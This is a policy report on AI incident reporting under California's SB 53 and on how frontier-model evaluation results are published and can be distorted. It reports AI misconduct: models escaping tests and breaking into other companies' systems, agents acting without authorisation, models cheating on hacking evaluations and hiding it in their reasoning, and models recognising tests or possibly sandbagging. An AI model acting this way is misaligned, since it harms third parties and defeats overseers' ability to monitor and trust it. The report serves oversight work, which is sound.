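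Public notices also warn people whom the developer might never think to contact. A regulator could alert other AI developers privately, since there are only a few of them. But a model that escapes onto the internet could harm anyone whose computer is online, and officials cannot warn all those people confidentially.

Publication also puts pressure on a company's managers. After the Hugging Face disclosures, legislators held a hearing and the attorney general began an investigation. Neither would have been likely if Cal OES had received a confidential report and filed it. But the pressure falls on companies that disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic faced weeks of bad publicity, while a rival that had kept similar incidents quiet would have faced none. This is a strong argument for making disclosure compulsory, so that honest companies are not at a disadvantage.

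### Designing a duty to report

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries where accidents can be serious, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They identified seven choices that anyone setting up a reporting system has to make. The last column applies these choices to SB 53.

| Choice | Wei and Heim's options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Some of each |
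| Who reports to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims and others; officials or independent bodies | Developers and the public, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and security breaches that hurt someone |
| How far the danger went | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
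| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, optional sharing with officials, yearly summary |

Wei and Heim warn that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability. A company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it for them. They suggest governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing lessons, modelled on aviation's, and another that lets citizens' complaints trigger an audit. SB 53 sends every report to one office, and the attorney general can seek fines under the same law.

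The level of danger matters as much. Wei and Heim call a flaw in a test environment a hazard, and say it becomes a situation once it is exposed to the outside world. If a model then does something that could have hurt someone but doesn't, they call that a near miss. The Hugging Face intrusion did harm a company, but by SB 53's standard of 50 casualties or $1 billion it was at most a near miss. California will therefore learn little from the smaller failures that come before a disaster, though these are probably far more common.

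Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. They cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but some came through at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. In the Hugging Face case, the victim published its account before the developer did. The portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page accepts confidential reports from anyone, but a victim would have to know that the attacker was a frontier model to report it there.

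*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, warns that vague or sweeping requirements could discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm officials with poor reports. It proposes that governments first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, and let people report lesser harms voluntarily. An agency with few staff could manage that. The federal AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter version of the proposal, argues that a government could start small and expand the system later.

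SB 53 is close to the mandatory half of this proposal, and the events of 2026 exposed a weakness in it. If "severe" means that people have died, officials will learn of dangerous behaviour too late. Legislators could keep the reporting duty narrow but, as with Minnesota's list of hospital errors, base it on a plain fact, such as a model entering another organisation's computers without permission. That rule would have covered both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents. A separate rule on deception would still be necessary to cover a model that deceives its developer while staying within the developer's own systems.

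In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53. The title refers to a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check that evidence. The guide counts the way officials sort incoming incident reports among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It also calls on the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Its contributors have close ties to both sides of the bargain. One has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

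LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but it has no similar rule for incident logs. An official who doubts a report six months later may find that the company has deleted the logs needed to check it.

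California may soon expand its requirements for AI developers. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes, including expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include more incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

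Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, and that an earlier start requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. Without one, a law passed in 2027 would start in January 2028. Even with wider reporting, the public would still get the same yearly summary unless legislators changed the exemption from the records law.

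### Too few companies to hide among

The yearly summaries must be anonymous, which is difficult when only a handful of companies report. Suppose California's summary for 2026 described "one incident in which models under test entered the systems of a company that hosts AI software". Anyone who read the news in July would know the developer was OpenAI. Outsiders can identify a developer, as they can a patient in health records, by matching a few ordinary facts to what they already know.

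Officials could remove facts from a summary until it fitted several developers. With only five large developers, though, almost any useful detail rules some of them out. For example, only some release models that people can download, and only some build software for robots. A summary that hid which developers were involved might say only that there had been two losses of control, which would be too vague to help another developer prevent a similar incident.

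Totals can also reveal how many reports a company filed, at least to other developers. If two developers filed seven reports between them, the one that filed two knows that the other filed five.

The laws require the information in the summary to be anonymised, so officials cannot solve this problem by naming companies there. But anonymity here protects a company's reputation, which is a much weaker interest than a patient's privacy. It might be better to name the developer and withhold the dangerous details. Readers could then also see whether a company had the same problem again, which anonymous totals conceal.

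Naming companies creates a problem, because a developer that looks harder for incidents will report more of them, as carmakers with better crash data do. Suppose two developers each have 50 reportable incidents in a year, and one notices 80 percent of them because it has good monitoring, while the other notices 20 percent. If both report every incident they notice, the first will report 40 and the second 10.

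| | Actual incidents | Share noticed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, first year | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Careful developer, second year | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Careless developer, both years | 50 | 20% | 10 |

In the second year, the careful developer has halved its incidents and has half as many as its rival, but it still files twice as many reports. The wording of California's law adds to the problem. The 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never checks its logs has nothing to report and misses no deadline.

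Regulators could reduce this reward for carelessness by requiring developers to publish how much of their models' activity they monitor. They could also check a random sample of logs themselves, and punish a company for incidents it should have noticed rather than for the number it reports. Illinois's auditors might do some of this checking from 2028. California and New York do not require comparable audits.

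### One incident in three versions

Tiered disclosure means giving the public, researchers and officials different levels of detail about the same matter. An invented incident shows how this could work. Larkfield, a frontier developer, is testing an agent that does office work. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to enter a parcel company's booking system and changes 312 delivery addresses. Larkfield stops the agent after five hours, and nobody is hurt.

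Larkfield had run the test 20,000 times, and its monitoring software had covered 12,000 of those runs. The software flagged 12 attempts to enter outside systems, and only this one was known to have succeeded.

| | Public notice | Researcher's file | Regulator's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was involved | Larkfield, its model and "a delivery company" | The same, with the exact version of the model | Also the parcel company and the staff responsible |
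| What happened | An agent under test entered another company's system and changed 312 records | A timeline of the agent's actions, without the password or a usable method | Complete logs, including the method |
| How often | 12 attempts in 12,000 monitored runs, out of 20,000 | Details of all 12 attempts and how the monitor found them | Logs of the 8,000 unmonitored runs |
| Response | Stopped after five hours, with the date of the fix | Results of the same test before and after the fix | Internal messages showing who knew what, and when |

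The public notice would let other companies check their own files for old passwords. It would also let readers see that the count of 12 is probably too low. If agents behaved the same way in the unmonitored runs, they made about 20 attempts in all, including about eight that nobody saw. Larkfield could delay the notice until the parcel company had changed its password.

Researchers could test whether the monitor was missing certain kinds of attempt, and whether the fix worked or only taught the model to avoid one file. They could not establish whether managers had ignored earlier warnings, a question that METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate at OpenAI. The regulator could establish this, because its records on the incident would include the internal messages. It could also search the 8,000 unmonitored runs for undetected attempts.

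If Larkfield decided which researchers could see the middle file, it could exclude its critics, and a regulator embarrassed by its own slow response might do the same. An independent panel with published criteria would be safer. The file could also leak, so it should contain nothing that people could use to cause harm.

Larkfield would not have to produce any of these files under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive its developer.

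## Published evaluation results for frontier AI models

California keeps developers' incident reports confidential but requires large frontier developers to publish some of what they learn from testing their models. Developers, academics and government testers also publish other results voluntarily. People can learn about a model's dangers from an evaluation before the model has hurt anyone.

### System cards and California's risk assessments

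Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the model and its evaluation results. They often compare the new model with their previous one. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. Readers need the actual rates to judge such a claim. A fall from 20 percent to 10 percent and a fall from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent both halve the risk, but only a model with the 0.1 percent rate might be safe enough to give access to a bank account.

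SB 53 makes part of this practice mandatory. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or security. If a developer uses a model only internally, it instead sends a summary of the risks to Cal OES, and the public has no right to see that summary. Any such assessment of the unreleased OpenAI model that helped break into Hugging Face would therefore probably have stayed confidential.

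The law lets each developer choose its own tests and limits, so outsiders mostly check whether a company has kept its promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Each tier requires particular safety measures. But OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July, or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

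OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published results under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest rating. The Midas Project objected that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing, because the framework and the system cards are public. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the law, since it may have rated the models without publishing the ratings, or it may consider the older assessments equivalent. Either way, readers cannot work out which safety measures OpenAI's own rules required for Astra. The missing tier for loss of control is especially awkward because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment that summer.

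The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the potential violation was embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. But if the office penalises companies only for breaking their own commitments, they have a reason to make fewer of them.

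### What two governments publish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, is the US government's main public tester of AI models. It replaced the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and has since been renamed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's duties include evaluating both American and "adversary" systems. Its recent public assessments have focused on Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons.

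CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores and margins of error on each test for a Chinese model and several named rivals. It also describes the software that ran the tests, the computing budgets, and which safeguards were active. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so outsiders can repeat many of the tests under the same conditions.

They cannot repeat all of them. CAISI keeps some questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Its evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, suggests why this matters. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about two months behind the leading American ones. On CAISI's tests, it was about eight months behind, as CAISI reported in May 2026. These are three of the results:

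| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Public software tasks (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Private software tasks (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek was 5 points behind Claude on the public software tasks and 16 behind on the private ones. DeepSeek may have trained on the public questions, but the wider gap does not prove it. Claude also fell much further behind GPT-5.5 on the private test than on the public one, so the private test may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not drop those where DeepSeek did well.

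To combine 16 tests into one score, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI's method estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance. As with hospital star ratings, the total depends on the weights. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, so a reader who cares only about hacking would do better to look at those tests separately.

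The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a different approach in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, by combining its findings into trends without naming any model or developer. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks, for example, rose from under 9 percent in late 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025. AISI had tested more than 30 models over two years and, before the report, had mainly shared the results with other officials and the companies. It normally ran each task ten times per model. It described how it calculated its margins of error but withheld details of its most dangerous tests.

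These trends can help a legislator decide whether AI needs more regulation, but they do not help anyone hold a particular company to account. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it tested. For requests about biological misuse, finding one took an expert 10 minutes with one system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. AISI did not name the two systems, although a hospital or bank choosing between them would want to know which one took longer to jailbreak. AISI has since published some evaluations that name models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

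CAISI's reports are easier to check, but CAISI is an American agency that mostly assesses Chinese companies, and it may want those companies to look bad. It announced its first DeepSeek evaluation under the headline *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But it has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. DeepSeek and Z.ai have the models and the published settings, so they could challenge a false result on any of the public tests.

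### How test conditions change a score

A score measures how a model performed under particular conditions, so comparing scores from different conditions is like comparing hospitals without allowing for how ill their patients were.

Evaluation results depend partly on how much work the tester lets the model do. Testers measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), AISI gave models increasing token budgets for hacking tasks and estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

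Newer models made better use of large computing budgets, so a low limit can also make AI progress look slower than it is. AISI's estimate of the rate of recent progress was about 60 percent higher with the larger budget. CAISI gave every model the same limited budget on each of its main software tests. If AISI's pattern holds there too, the limit held back the strongest models most and made GLM-5.2 look closer to them than it was. Larger budgets do not always help, though. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

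The wording of a prompt can also affect how a model ranks. CAISI ran its maths tests with a prompt, supplied by Z.ai, that specified how the model should set out its answer. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. On one maths test, GLM-5.2 came second of five models with 97.8 percent, and a drop of that size would have put it last.

The number of attempts can change a result even more. Suppose one model has a 50 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Each tries every task five times:

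| What the tester reports | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on a single attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 97% | 50% |
| Tasks solved on all five attempts | 3% | 50% |

If the tasks are hacking attacks, the middle row is the most worrying, because an attacker who fails can often try again. The last row is the relevant one for someone who wants an AI system to pay invoices.

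An average over ten attempts, which is what AISI's trends report gives, would not tell these two models apart.

Testers must also decide whether to leave on a model's safeguards, such as the filters developers often add to block dangerous requests or answers. For its ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with these filters switched off, because a refusal would have looked like an inability to do the task. It switched them back on to test the safeguards. Readers need the results with filters on to judge what a criminal could do with the public version, and the results with filters off to judge what would happen if someone got round the filters or stole the model.

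How testers access a model can also affect the results. In 2024 about 50 experts tested five leading models on questions that voters might ask, and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They used the interfaces that AI companies offer to programmers. According to a Las Vegas Sun article about the test, these do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. People who used the chatbots might therefore have got better or worse information than the test suggested.

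Testers could ask the same questions through both routes and publish the results side by side. Even a test of the public website may not reflect every voter's experience, because answers can vary between users, as Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

### Gaming by developers

Developers can improve a published score by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies use the resulting ranking in their marketing. The researchers studied about two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta had tested 27 versions before it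 released its Llama 4 models.

Choosing the best score from many versions of a model raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves a score about 10 points up or down, a company that submits 27 identical models will get a highest score that is, on average, about 20 points too high. Researchers saw this kind of variation when they submitted two identical copies of a model and received scores 17 points apart.

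Large companies also got more data from the site. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30 percent. In an experiment, they trained one version of a model without data from the site and another with a large share of it. On a test resembling the Arena, the version trained without the data won 23.5 percent of its contests, and the other won 49.9 percent. Adding the data did not improve the model's score on a general knowledge test, which suggests that it made the model better at winning votes on the site but not more capable overall.

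Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The site's operators said that any developer could test models privately and that doing so helped companies find the versions people liked. Even if that is true, a reader who sees only the winning score still needs to know how many other versions the company discarded.

Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, sometimes by accident, because developers train on text from the internet. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new questions in the style of a popular public test (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions. Models that were better at reproducing the old questions tended to drop further, as one would expect if they had seen those questions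 in training. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of the problem.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A model can also inflate its own score by cheating. In hacking tests, a model is supposed to find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated computer system, but some models instead search the internet for the solution or attack the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model it checked tried to cheat in some attempts without being told to. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating, and that model may have missed some.

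Asking a model whether it had cheated did not work well. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore had staff read the records of its published tests to check that cheating had not raised the scores. This takes time, and a more capable model might hide its methods better.

When a model cheats often, the choice of how to count it can matter more than anything else in the test. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, again measured by how long a human would take:

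| How METR counted attempts at cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these estimates robust. If it had published only the first estimate, readers would have seen a precise-looking number without knowing how much it depended on the way cheating was counted.

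Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, much as nursing homes bring in extra staff when inspectors visit. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

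A model can recognise a test without acting differently in it. For its trends report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models had deliberately performed badly. It found no model that had written about doing so, but in a few cases models noticed the test and changed their behaviour. Models often leave cheating out of their written reasoning, so a search of that reasoning could also miss deliberate failure.

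In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model's misbehaviour and told METR about it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A published fall in misbehaviour could therefore reflect either better behaviour or better concealment, and outsiders could not tell which without access to the company's internal systems.

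### Results that could help attackers

Criminals can use detailed results to choose a model. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, and that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. But CAISI probably revealed little that criminals couldn't have learned themselves, because anyone could download GLM-5.2 and ask it the same questions. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its safeguards.

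Only the developer of a closed model can change it. If AISI had named the system that took 10 minutes to jailbreak, attackers might have targeted it before the company could fix the weakness. But leaving the system unnamed also means the company doesn't have to explain the weakness to its customers. AISI could tell the developer first and, once the flaw is fixed, publish the system's name and how long the attack took, while keeping the jailbreak itself secret.

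Testers can also publish a finding and keep the method secret. AISI reported that people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for viral recovery (producing live virus in a laboratory), compared with people who used only the internet. It did not publish the details of its high-risk tasks. Legislators can act on the finding without those details, but outside scientists need them to check how closely the tasks resembled the work of making a weapon.

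### Remedies and their costs

Reporting standards are the remedy that requires the least work. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up after consulting 23 experts, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it explain what threat a test represents, how they graded the answers, which version of the model they used, how hard they tried to get its best performance, and how human experts did. They should already have most of this information. The standard can help readers spot a weak test, but not tell whether the developer reported the results honestly or left out an unfavourable test.

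Some improvements to reporting would require more testing. AISI wants testers to publish how a score changes with the computing budget instead of a single figure. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million could make an attempt up to 20 times as expensive. Testers could save money by using the larger budget only for tasks that a model fails with the smaller one. NIST's guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks is still a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

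Keeping test questions private makes it harder for developers to train for them, but it also prevents readers from checking whether the questions are fair. Testers could publish a sample and replace those questions with new ones. Even then, a developer may be able to see the private questions when testers send them to a model on the developer's servers. CAISI avoided this with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by running them on servers it controlled, but it could not do this with the American models, which it reached through cloud services. Private questions may therefore be better hidden from Chinese developers of open-weight models than from American developers of closed ones.

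Outside testers can check what a company reports, but they currently usually need its permission. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on confidential information, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

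A legal right of access would let testers evaluate a model without the company's permission, and return after publishing unfavorable results. It would also require enough qualified testers. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on an OpenAI policy proposal, notes that outside audits and comparable transparency reports depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. A law could start with the few groups that already test frontier models, but companies would need some way to object if a tester was careless or worked for a rival.

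Outside testing can also cause harm. AISI gets versions of models with the hacking filters switched off, and it sometimes gives these models internet access to imitate a human attacker's conditions. On 28 July 2026 its staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If more groups had a right to use such models, more would need secure laboratories, which would raise the cost of testing and might exclude small nonprofits.

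Testers can hold back results until a flaw is fixed, as officials can with incident reports. Developers can instead publish results on time and delay the model's release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai published its new model's hacking scores in August 2026 but held back the downloadable version for two weeks while security partners tested it. Delay is more valuable for an open-weight model because its developer cannot recall it once it is released. But the developer loses sales during the delay, and two weeks may be too short for a thorough test.

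Delaying the results while people use the model is harder to justify. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so with a six-month delay, customers would not have seen the results for GPT-5.6 until after its successor came out. A developer could publish the overall finding at once and set a date for releasing the details. Meanwhile, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the full document, a short code calculated from the text. Readers could later use the code to confirm that nobody had altered the document, though not that its findings were correct.
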